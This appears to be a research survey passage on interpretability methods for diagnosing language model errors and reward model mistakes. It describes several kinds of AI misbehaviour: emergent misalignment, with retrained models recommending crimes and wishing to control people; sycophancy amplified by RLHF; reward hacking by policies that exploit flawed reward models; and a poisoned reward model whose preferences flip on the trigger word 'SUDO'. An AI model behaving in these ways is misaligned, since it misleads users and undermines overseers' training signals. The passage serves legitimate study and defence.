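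They then studied 667 questions where irrelevant passages had been deliberately added to the supplied documents. When the model was right, more influence flowed among the words of the question, especially in the early layers. When it was wrong, more flowed from the question to parts of the answer that matched the documents. The researchers interpret this second pattern as the model matching the documents on the surface before working out the question's meaning.

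To test this interpretation, they changed the attention weights while the model was answering. In the early layers, they multiplied attention within the question by 1.5 and halved attention to the documents. In later layers, they multiplied attention between the question and the emerging answer by 1.5. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, a gain of about 34 correct answers.

This is better evidence than a repaired example, because the total includes any answers the change made worse. But the researchers tested the change on the same 667 questions that had led them to it. They also changed three things at once and didn't compare the result with other ways of reweighting attention. The improvement suggests the model attended too little to the question, but doesn't establish that this caused most of the errors.

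### When a model writes faulty code

In *CodeCircuit*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied circuit-based verification to short programs written by Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. They built a graph for each line of code and had GPT-4o label the line as right or wrong. The method's AUROC was 79.9% for Python, 72.2% for C++ and 68.1% for Java, while no baseline exceeded 59.1%. The lead author of the original method also co-led this study, so it is not an independent replication.

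When He and colleagues trained the classifier on one programming language and tested it on another, the AUROC was only between 53.2% and 62.2%, although they describe the results as generalising well across languages. The classifier beat the model's own confidence each time, but that baseline was barely better than guessing. As with the mathematics problems, most of what the classifier learned was specific to its training data.

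In the same study, the model wrote `high = mid` instead of `high = mid - 1` in a binary search, which repeatedly halves the range that may contain a number. This mistake can make the program run forever. When the researchers suppressed one feature, which they interpreted as a tendency towards "greedy matching", the model wrote the correct line. This result has the same limitations as the arithmetic repairs.

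### Where the wrong steps lie

The two verification studies differ on how right and wrong steps are arranged when their graph measurements are compressed to two dimensions and plotted. Zhao and colleagues found the wrong steps in a dense group inside the wider spread of right ones, with some regions containing only right steps. They suggest that many errors are near misses, and that some patterns of computation occur only in sound reasoning. In the other study, He and colleagues describe the reverse, a dense group of right lines inside a wider spread of wrong ones, but they call their result consistent with the earlier one. They also report a region with only right lines.

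The difference may come from the labels. GPT-4o was instructed to mark every line after the first violation of the task as wrong, even if the line itself was sound, so the wrong group contains many kinds of line. Zhao and colleagues discarded everything after the first wrong step, so their wrong group contains only first mistakes. Their right group is mixed and, for GSM8K, includes introductory phrases and restatements of the question, which the labelling instructions automatically counted as correct. A region with only right steps may therefore include steps with nothing to get wrong.

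The plots are also weak evidence. They come from principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most, and those directions may have little to do with errors. The studies provide no evidence that failures generally have a characteristic place or shape inside language models.

### Could length or difficulty explain the differences?

The labels in the code study cause a more serious problem, because later lines are more likely to be labelled wrong. Suppose half of a set of ten-line programs are entirely right. In the other half, the first error is equally likely to be on any line, and every line from there on counts as wrong. Someone who ranked the lines by line number alone, without looking inside the model or reading the code, would get an AUROC of 71%. That is close to the real results for Java and C++. He and colleagues don't report how well line number predicts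 errors in their data. They report that the AUROC rose from about 80% to nearly 92% as programs grew from 10 to 30 lines, which they take as a sign of robustness. The increase could also mean that line number had become a better predictor of errors.

The graphs contain plenty of information about position in the text. In both studies, the total number of active features is among the measurements that best distinguish correct output from incorrect output. In Zhao and colleagues' version of Llama, up to 128 features can be active for each token in each of 32 layers, so this total should rise almost in proportion to the length of the text so far.

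Difficulty could have a similar effect, since a model may process a hard problem differently whether or not it gets the answer right. In one test, Zhao and colleagues built graphs at the end of the previous step, before the model had written the step in question. On GSM8K, the classifier did just as well with these graphs (an AUROC of 70.3%, compared with 70.2%), so the signal there was present before the model wrote the mistake. The model might already have settled on a wrong move, but the classifier might also be recognising hard questions or late steps.

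The arithmetic result is more convincing. The AUROC rose from 86.0% before the step to 92.5% after it, so the step itself added predictive information. The method also still beat the baselines when the researchers tested expressions with five, seven and ten operations separately, so the length of the expression can't be the whole explanation, though the position of the step still could be.

The retrieval study's samples contain equal numbers of right and wrong answers, but the team didn't match them for length or difficulty. Longer answers could produce longer chains of influence, but they wouldn't obviously produce denser graphs, since larger graphs tend to be sparser. Length therefore probably doesn't fully explain the difference in density. The right answers may still have come from easier questions.

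Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, used graphs of how the steps in a model's written reasoning depend on each other to predict whether three models answered graduate-level science questions correctly. These graphs do not describe what happens inside the model. A simple baseline that used only the length of the reasoning had an accuracy of between 57.6% and 65.9%, and the graphs improved on this by between 3.4 and 7.8 percentage points. The graphs caught fewer than 8% of the individual steps that contained false claims or miscalculations. Wrong reasoning was typically longer in these models, whereas wrong answers in the retrieval study had shorter chains of influence. A classifier that learned to use length on one task could therefore make wrong predictions on another.

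### Comparing two possible next words

Researchers can hold length and difficulty constant by comparing two continuations of the same text. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the first token at which a model's answer went wrong and an alternative token that would have corrected it. They then used layer-wise relevance propagation, the method behind the horse heatmaps, to divide the difference between the two tokens' scores among the input tokens and the model's internal states.

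The team collected 926 failures of small Qwen3 models on four benchmarks, covering instructions, agent tasks, mathematics and code, but only about a fifth gave such a clean pair. Many of the others may have had no single point of failure.

In one example, a user asked for a travel itinerary without any commas, and the smallest model wrote a comma anyway. The word "commas" in the instruction hardly counted against this choice, though it clearly did in a larger model. Giving too little weight to relevant words was the most common pattern on all four benchmarks. This partly restates the error, because a model that breaks an instruction has by definition given it too little weight. But the attributions do identify words that matter, since hiding about two of the highest-scoring words, on average, was enough to change the wrong choice.

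For most of the clean failures outside mathematics, the scores of the input words were enough to suggest an explanation. When they were not, a graph sometimes helped. One model should have begun its answer with a pair of angle brackets but wrote "First" instead, although the instructions contained strong evidence for the brackets. The graph showed that the evidence for the brackets overtook the evidence for "First" in layer 16, but contributions from later layers put "First" back ahead. The graph did not explain why those layers favoured the wrong word.

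Many of the mathematics failures remained unexplained even with a graph. In one, the model was calculating 1.0175 to the power of 20. It correctly wrote 1.4, but gave the next digit as 0 instead of 1. No word in the question obviously caused the error, and the researchers expect that explaining such errors will require tracing the calculation through individual neurons.

In *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models*, Aswal and Hudelot (2026) also compared a right and a wrong continuation, using a small model that fills in its whole answer gradually instead of writing from left to right. Each puzzle had two possible answers, a chain of facts leading to the right one, and other facts as distractions. They tested whether the model failed because it drew on the distractions. In 69 failures, the attributions concentrated on the facts that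 the model cited. But where the cited facts differed from the correct chain, the attributions did not distinguish the two. The study therefore does not clearly support the idea that this model fails by relying on the wrong facts. The audio models that Morais and colleagues studied likewise often attended to the right sound and still answered wrongly.

### Treating unsafe replies as errors

The same approach works for behaviour that is wrong because it is harmful. The main example is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly in general. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained copies of GPT-4o on bad advice about subjects such as health or car maintenance. When asked about other subjects, the copies sometimes recommended crimes or expressed a wish to control people.

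The OpenAI researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare the models before and after this training. They ranked the features by how much their average activation increased on 44 test prompts, then steered the models with the top ones. Strengthening a feature they named "toxic persona" made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the retrained models.

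This approach needs two closely related models, one with the fault and one without. A feature can also change a lot during training without causing the behaviour, so the ranking may miss the features that do cause it. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) therefore introduces a method that selects features using only the faulty model. The method gives this model the same prompt repeatedly until it has produced both a bad reply C and a good reply C′.

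For each reply, they want to know how much harder it would have been to produce without a particular feature. Let L be the loss on the reply, which is high when the model considers the reply unlikely. Let a_t be the model's internal values at token t of the prompt, and ā their average over many other prompts. The effect of feature i is the rise in loss when its contribution goes back to the average:

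ΔL = L(a_t·dᵢ replaced by ā·dᵢ) − L(a_t·dᵢ)

Measuring this directly would mean running the model again for each of about two million features. The researchers instead use a first-order approximation, which assumes that the loss changes along a straight line:

δᵢ,ₜ = −(g_t·dᵢ) × ((a_t − ā)·dᵢ)

Here g_t is the gradient of the loss with respect to a_t. The first factor, including the minus sign, measures how much strengthening the feature would help the model produce the reply. The second measures how far the feature is above its usual level. One gradient calculation per reply gives the scores for all the features. The final score is the difference between the two replies, averaged over the tokens and prompts:

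Δᵢ = mean[δᵢ,ₜ(C) − δᵢ,ₜ(C′)]

Suppose a feature is three units above its average, and each extra unit lowers the loss on the bad reply by 0.2 and raises the loss on the good one by 0.1. It scores 0.6 for the bad reply and −0.3 for the good one, a difference of 0.9. Another feature is ten units above its average, and each extra unit lowers the loss on both replies by 0.05, so it scores 0.5 for both and the difference is zero. If the second feature increased more during training, a ranking by change in activation would put it first, although it doesn't favour the bad reply over the good one.

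Because both replies follow the same prompt, the prompt's difficulty and length cancel out. The studies of reasoning could do the same by sampling several answers to each question and comparing the right answers with the wrong ones. However, the method scores features only on the prompt, so it can miss a feature that becomes active while the model writes its reply.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing tried the method on two faulty models. They collected 35 pairs of replies from the first, which had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become broadly misaligned, and 148 pairs from the second, which sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. For each model, they took the 100 features with the highest scores and the 100 whose activation differed most between the faulty model and a separate well-behaved one. They then steered with each feature and had GPT-5 grade the new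 replies.

In both cases, more of the features chosen by attribution could steer a model towards or away from the bad behaviour, and their average effect was larger. This is a fair test of the ranking because steering measures a feature's effect independently of the formula that selected it. It doesn't test whether the method can find unknown faults, since someone must already know which replies are bad.

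The same feature had the highest score in both cases. The researchers named it "provocative", because it responds most to emotional political argument and is associated with words such as "outrage" and "unacceptable". It also had the strongest effect of all the tested features when used to steer a well-behaved model, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing say that the feature causes both problems, but the 53% and 40% show only that adding it can produce them. Replies written with the feature added were aggressive and often violent in tone, and a grader would probably mark many such replies as misaligned whatever had caused them. Evidence about the original faults has to come from weakening features in the faulty models. The researchers did this too, and weakening many of the top features reduced the bad behaviour. That supports using the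 method to find features that contribute to a known fault, though a feature the two faults share need not be the main cause of either.

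## What do a reward model's mistakes reveal?

The models in the last examples learned bad behaviour from bad training data. A language model can also learn bad behaviour from a reward model that gives high scores to the wrong responses. If developers found those responses first, they could repair the reward model before using it.

### How a reward model learns

The training data consist of prompts x, each with a response y₊ that a person preferred and a response y₋ that the person rejected. The usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the difference between the two scores into a probability:

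P(y₊ preferred to y₋) = σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋))

where r is the score and σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). Training minimises the average of

−log σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋))

If the preferred response scores two points higher, the probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of responses to the same prompt, so a single score means little by itself.

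In this notation, a mistake is a pair with r(x, y₋) > r(x, y₊). But the label is often one person's choice, and people disagree. Suppose 70% of people prefer response A to response B. The loss is lowest when A scores log(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85 points higher. A model that learns this gap exactly still "errs" on the 30% of labels that favour B, so an auditor who collects its errors on such pairs will collect minority opinions. Asking several people about each pair helps. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that preference models disagree with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations on responses with faults such as flattery, wordiness and vagueness.

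### Why a rare mistake matters

A classifier that errs on one input in 1,000 is often good enough. A reward model's rare mistakes are more dangerous because training pushes the language model, called the policy in this setting, towards whatever scores highest. Developers typically maximise

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting policy)

where the KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and β sets the penalty for moving. The ideal solution gives each response a probability proportional to

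π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

where π₀ is the starting policy. Suppose all its responses deserve a score of zero, but one in 1,000 has a quirk that the reward model overrates by two points. With β = 1, the quirk spreads to 0.7% of responses. With β = 0.5 it spreads to 5%, and with β = 0.2 to 96%. If the reward model underrated the quirk by two points instead, the quirk would only become rarer. Test accuracy counts both mistakes equally, but overrating does far more damage here.

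Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this drift for responses that endorse a belief the user has expressed. To a first approximation, its direction depends on whether such responses have a higher average reward than the rest. In the notation above, if a share p of the starting policy's responses agree with the user, relaxing the penalty initially changes that share at the rate

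dp / d(1/β) = p(1 − p) × (mean reward if agreeing − mean reward if not)

This formula doesn't include the error rate, so a reward model can push a policy towards flattery even if it makes no more mistakes than usual on the flattering responses in a test set. Shapira and colleagues found that such reward gaps were common and caused drift in every configuration they tried.

### Generating failures with the reward model

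Ordinary test pairs may contain none of the responses that a policy would discover. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, therefore use the reward model to generate its own failures. Their method, REFORM, works as follows:

1. Take the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss. Earlier work suggested that these have the most influence on what a reward model learns.
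2. For each pair, write a bad response that scores too high. A language model trained on reversed preferences proposes its five likeliest next tokens, and REFORM picks the one that maximises r + α log π, where π is the token's probability. The second term keeps the text readable.
3. Write a good response that scores too low, using a language model trained on the original preferences and steering towards low rewards.
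4. Keep the bad response if it outscores the pair's original good one, and the good response if it scores below the original bad one.
5. Add the failures to the training data with their intended labels, and train a new reward model from scratch.

REFORM starts from the pairs with the lowest loss, which the reward model gets right most confidently, rather than from recorded mistakes. It can therefore find failures where an ordinary error analysis would find none.

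Pathmanathan and Huang tested the method on two public preference datasets, Anthropic HH and PKU BeaverTails. They altered responses by padding them or by capitalising, repeating or misspelling harmful words, and measured how often the reward model stopped choosing the right response. The retrained models were more robust on average, though not to capitalisation. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on the first dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the second. With 512 test pairs per dataset, those drops are three and nine pairs, which could easily be chance. Retraining from scratch worked better than fine-tuning the existing model on the failures alone, which cut its accuracy on the second dataset to 51.5%, barely better than guessing.

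Some of the generated "failures" are debatable. In one example, a user asks what to put in someone's shampoo bottle as a prank. The response that people had rejected suggests dirt, cat litter and crushed vitamins, and scores 0.73. REFORM's supposedly better response is a rambling refusal full of spelling mistakes, and scores −3.56. The researchers used harmfulness to decide whether a generated response belonged in the "preferred" class, so a garbled refusal qualifies. A user might reasonably disagree that it is better, and retraining on many such pairs could teach a reward model to overrate refusals.

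Pathmanathan and Huang also point out that REFORM finds examples of failure but not the reasons for them. Someone would still have to work out what the examples have in common.

### Preferences that flip when the wording changes

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) creates mistakes from pairs that the reward model initially gets right. In one version, GPT-4o rewords the parts of each response that most affect the score, without changing the meaning, until the preference flips. In another, the better response ends with an added warning that it may be harmful or misleading, and the worse one ends with an added sentence calling it helpful and safe. The paper also tests a deliberately poisoned reward model, whose preferences reverse when the prompt contains the word "SUDO".

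To detect flipped pairs, they passed the reward model's internal values through a sparse autoencoder, averaged each feature over a response's tokens, and subtracted one response's averages from the other's. They then trained a small classifier to distinguish flipped pairs from the originals using these differences. To repair the preferences, they trained a correction that adds a weighted sum of the features to each score. The training objective rewards correcting flipped pairs and penalises changing the scores of the original pairs.

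The table gives results on Anthropic HH as percentages. The first two columns of figures show how accurately the classifier detected paraphrased pairs, and the last two show what share of flipped pairs the correction repaired.

| Reward model | Detection, raw values | Detection, autoencoder features | Paraphrases repaired | Added sentences repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 50.9 | 94.6 | 20.5 | 81.3 |
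| Skywork-Qwen3-4B | 56.1 | 94.9 | 33.3 | 95.2 |
| Beaver-7B | 54.1 | 92.1 | 65.3 | 100.0 |
| Poisoned-Reward-7B | 51.4 | 92.7 | 26.6 | 92.0 |

The autoencoder computes its features from the raw values, so those values must also contain the information behind the detection results. The features only make that information easier for this classifier to use. The classifier may also be detecting GPT-4o's style rather than the cause of the flip. Comparing the flipped pairs with paraphrased pairs whose preference stayed the same would help rule this out.

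The correction works well against added sentences, and the models still get 87% to 96% of the original pairs right. It helps much less with paraphrases. Three of the four models get well under half of the flipped pairs right, which is worse than picking a response at random. Suppressing the features that increased most under paraphrasing works better on some models but damages more of the original preferences.

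Responding to the added sentences may also not always be a mistake, since a warning that an answer may be misleading is some reason to trust it less. The study shows that these reward models respond strongly to text that vouches for a response or warns against it, but not whether a policy would learn to write such text.

### Testing explanations by rewriting responses

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu et al., 2026) trains a language model to explain why a reward model scores one response higher than another. It might suggest that the reward model favours a friendly tone. A second language model then adds that behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. The explanation passes if the lower score rises and the higher score falls. The researchers use these results to train the first model to produce more explanations that pass.

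For one reward model, the trained explainer's explanations passed both tests 48% of the time, compared with 36% for GPT-4o and 32% for the same explainer before it was trained using the tests. Passing both tests is better evidence for an explanation than plausibility alone, but an edit that makes a response friendlier may also change its length or clarity.

RewardExplainer receives two responses ranked by the reward model's scores, with no human preference for comparison, so it does not select for mistakes. Its explanations therefore include sensible preferences, such as answering the question directly, and someone has to pick out the suspicious ones afterwards. From 50 pairs, the team identified six possible biases in the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, including biases towards padding, polished language, confident wording, and repeating the user's context back to them.

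The researchers then took response pairs with human preferences and added one of these behaviours to the rejected response, creating a counter-evidence group for that behaviour. They fine-tuned three reward models on these pairs and compared the results with fine-tuning on as much ordinary preference data. The table shows per cent accuracy on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to superficial tricks, and then on its sycophancy category.

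| Reward model | Original | Ordinary data | Targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 70.2 / 68.6 | 74.8 / 66.2 | 77.8 / 72.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 / 77.6 | 76.2 / 72.4 | 78.7 / 78.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen3-1.7B | 76.9 / 79.5 | 77.6 / 76.2 | 78.0 / 77.1 |

More than half of the overall gain came from having more data of any kind. The targeted pairs made a clearer difference to sycophancy, which ordinary data made worse in all three models. These tests measured reward models, so they don't show whether a policy trained against the repaired versions would behave better.

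A related method does look for mistakes. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, search for attributes that a reward model likes and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dislikes. For each attribute A, they rewrite responses with and without it and measure two quantities:

R(A) = average rise in reward when A is present

J(A) = share of pairs in which the judge prefers the version with A

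An attribute A counts as a bias if R(A) > 0 and J(A) < 0.5. A language model proposes attributes based on high-scoring responses, and the search repeatedly keeps the most promising ones and tries variations on them. On Skywork-V2-8B, then the top model on the RewardBench 2 benchmark, the search produced 17 candidate biases. Ten of them passed a strict test on new prompts for both the reward model and the judge.

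The strangest mistake was the reward model's preference for triple spaces between words in answers about politics, which the search found through a typo in a sampled response. The model also favoured invented quotations from officials in answers about events that never happened. When the researchers followed up by adding subtle false details to such answers, the average reward rose by 2.52 points, although the judge preferred the falsified version only 16% of the time.

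Other findings depend more on the judge's taste. One of the ten "biases" is suggesting that a believer in a conspiracy theory see a mental health professional if the topic is causing distress, which many people would consider good advice.

In the same study, turning text into a list changed the reward by an average of only 0.02 points across a broad mixture of prompts, but raised it by 2.30 on requests for how-to guides. A list may well suit a how-to guide, so this preference isn't necessarily a fault, but the overall average doesn't show it.

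### Reading the whole reward model

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, build the explanation into the reward model. Their design, SARM, cuts a language model off at its middle layer, passes the values for the last token through a sparse autoencoder, and computes the reward directly from the features:

r(x, y) = Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ

where zᵢ is the strength of feature i and wᵢ is a weight learned from preference data. Each weight applies to every response, so together the weights summarise the whole model. GPT-4o names the features by reading passages that activate them. Features for ethical considerations and for calculations have positive weights, while features for offensive language and for harmful advice have negative ones.

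This transparency didn't make the model less accurate. The largest version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for a conventional reward model with more parameters. Changing the weight of one safety feature raised the scores of good responses to safety prompts and left other scores almost unchanged.

The weights don't show when a feature leads to the wrong choice, however reassuring they look. A wrong calculation can presumably activate the "calculations" feature as strongly as a right one. The feature names can also mislead. One of the three published passages for "ethical considerations" is a stock closing line that invites the user to ask more questions, so the positive weight may partly reward politeness.

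SARM would make this easy to check on errors, because the score difference between two responses is exactly Σᵢ wᵢ(zᵢ(y₊) − zᵢ(y₋)). Error-stratified attribution would only require comparing these terms between pairs the model ranks correctly and pairs it ranks incorrectly. A feature that often favours the rejected response on the incorrectly ranked pairs would be worth testing with edits. Zhang and colleagues instead explain the model as a whole.

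### Patterns in the preference data

Ravuru and Srivastava's method, UNMASK, proposes cues as code and screens them statistically. They also ran its first stages on the six subsets of RewardBench 2, looking for surface patterns that distinguish preferred from rejected responses. They did not test any reward model, so the results describe the benchmark's preferences and not what a model has learned from them.

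In the Focus subset, length and formatting were associated with rejected responses, and nine of the ten strongest patterns were structural features, not particular words. In the Safety subset, the strongest pattern was an apologetic refusal, with an odds ratio of 161 and a precision of 1.00, so essentially every example with the pattern had the same label. Length also mattered slightly in the Ties subset, which is meant to be neutral, with an odds ratio of 2.0. Markdown headers stood out in Factuality, and a teacherly opening stood out in Math. None of the 95 candidate patterns for Precise IF, which tests exact instruction-following, passed the screening.

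These patterns help predict which shortcuts the benchmark could expose. A reward model that simply favours long, heavily formatted responses should make many mistakes on Focus, where the worse response tends to have those features. If apologetic refusals are the preferred responses in Safety, as seems likely, a reward model that simply favours apologies would make almost no mistakes on pairs that contain such a refusal. The counter-evidence group for this shortcut would be harmless requests for which the apologetic refusal is the worse response.

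### Which known biases does each approach find?

The table lists the published findings on four well-known biases and other cues. A dash means that the bias is not among a study's main examples, but the method may still be able to find it.

| Study | Length | Formatting | Refusals | Flattery | Other cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathmanathan and Huang | Wordy text scored too low | Odd capitals | Scored too low | – | Misspellings |
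| *Preference Instability in Reward Models* | – | – | – | – | Warnings and endorsements |
| Wang and colleagues | – | Triple spaces | – | Praise for conspiracy believers' vigilance | Invented quotations |
| He and colleagues | Padding | – | – | Friendly, validating tone | Confident wording |
| Zhang and colleagues | – | – | – | – | Ethics, harmful advice, calculations |
| Ravuru and Srivastava (data only) | Yes | Yes | Apologetic refusals | – | Teacherly openings |

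The methods that look for mistakes or disagreements found most of the unexpected cues, such as triple spaces. RewardExplainer, which uses the reward model's ordinary judgements, mostly rediscovered familiar biases. But the studies used different reward models and prompts, so the table can't show which method is best.

A direct test on correct judgements can be enough to check for a bias that is already suspected. *One Bias After Another* (2026) describes a sycophancy test that takes only questions on which the reward model scores the right answer highest, then adds a user's suggestion to the prompt. Starting from right answers makes it clearer that the suggestion caused any change in the scores. All five reward models tested showed significant sycophancy, although the four newer ones did much better than the oldest.

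### Do trained policies exploit these mistakes?

The best evidence comes from a method that trains a policy to find the mistakes. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, reward this policy for responses that the target reward model R₁ scores highly and a second reward model R₂ scores poorly:

R₁(x, y) − λR₂(x, y), provided R₁(x, y) exceeds a threshold

Three leading reward models each had a different weakness. One gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. Human judges confirmed the mistake in 100%, 83% and 79% of the 50 pairs they checked for each model. The method depends on two reward models disagreeing, so it can't find a fault they share.

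For comparison, the team trained ordinary policies for three times the training length that gave the best results. These policies produced confirmed mistakes in 18% to 24% of pairs, so ordinary training does lead policies to overrated responses, but much less often than a deliberate search does.

Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 of the discovered failures to a reward model's training data, each paired with a better response. Policies trained against the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as usual. They also trained more stably than policies whose reward model had learned from randomly chosen bad responses, which suggests the discovered failures were especially useful. In a simulated setting where the team could measure true quality, the best policy improved only slightly, so the main benefit was a later and smaller decline. The whole procedure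 took three times as much computing as standard training.

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) report a similar benefit from a different kind of search. They edit a rejected response, for example by swapping words, until it outscores the preferred one. During training, they penalise the reward model whenever an altered text scores higher than the original. Combining several kinds of alteration reduced reward hacking, in which a policy earns high rewards for poor responses, and produced better-aligned policies.

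These experiments show that repairing discovered mistakes can help a policy, but they don't trace a single cue from a reward model's errors to a policy's behaviour. Bukharin and colleagues found the punctuation fault in a very large reward model, but ran their policy experiments with smaller reward models that they trained themselves. They didn't show that an ordinary policy learned to leave out punctuation, or that removing this fault stopped it. In Lai and colleagues' experiment, a policy deteriorated when trained against a reward model that often chose well for unsound reasons, but that result doesn't identify a particular cue either.

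Such a test would also have to check for side effects. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that if a reward model relies on several related cues, correcting one can redirect the policy towards the others. After a correction for length, the most likely substitutes are flattery and confident language. The paper also cites work by Bu and colleagues in which two corrections for length weakened the link between length and reward, but more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer response.
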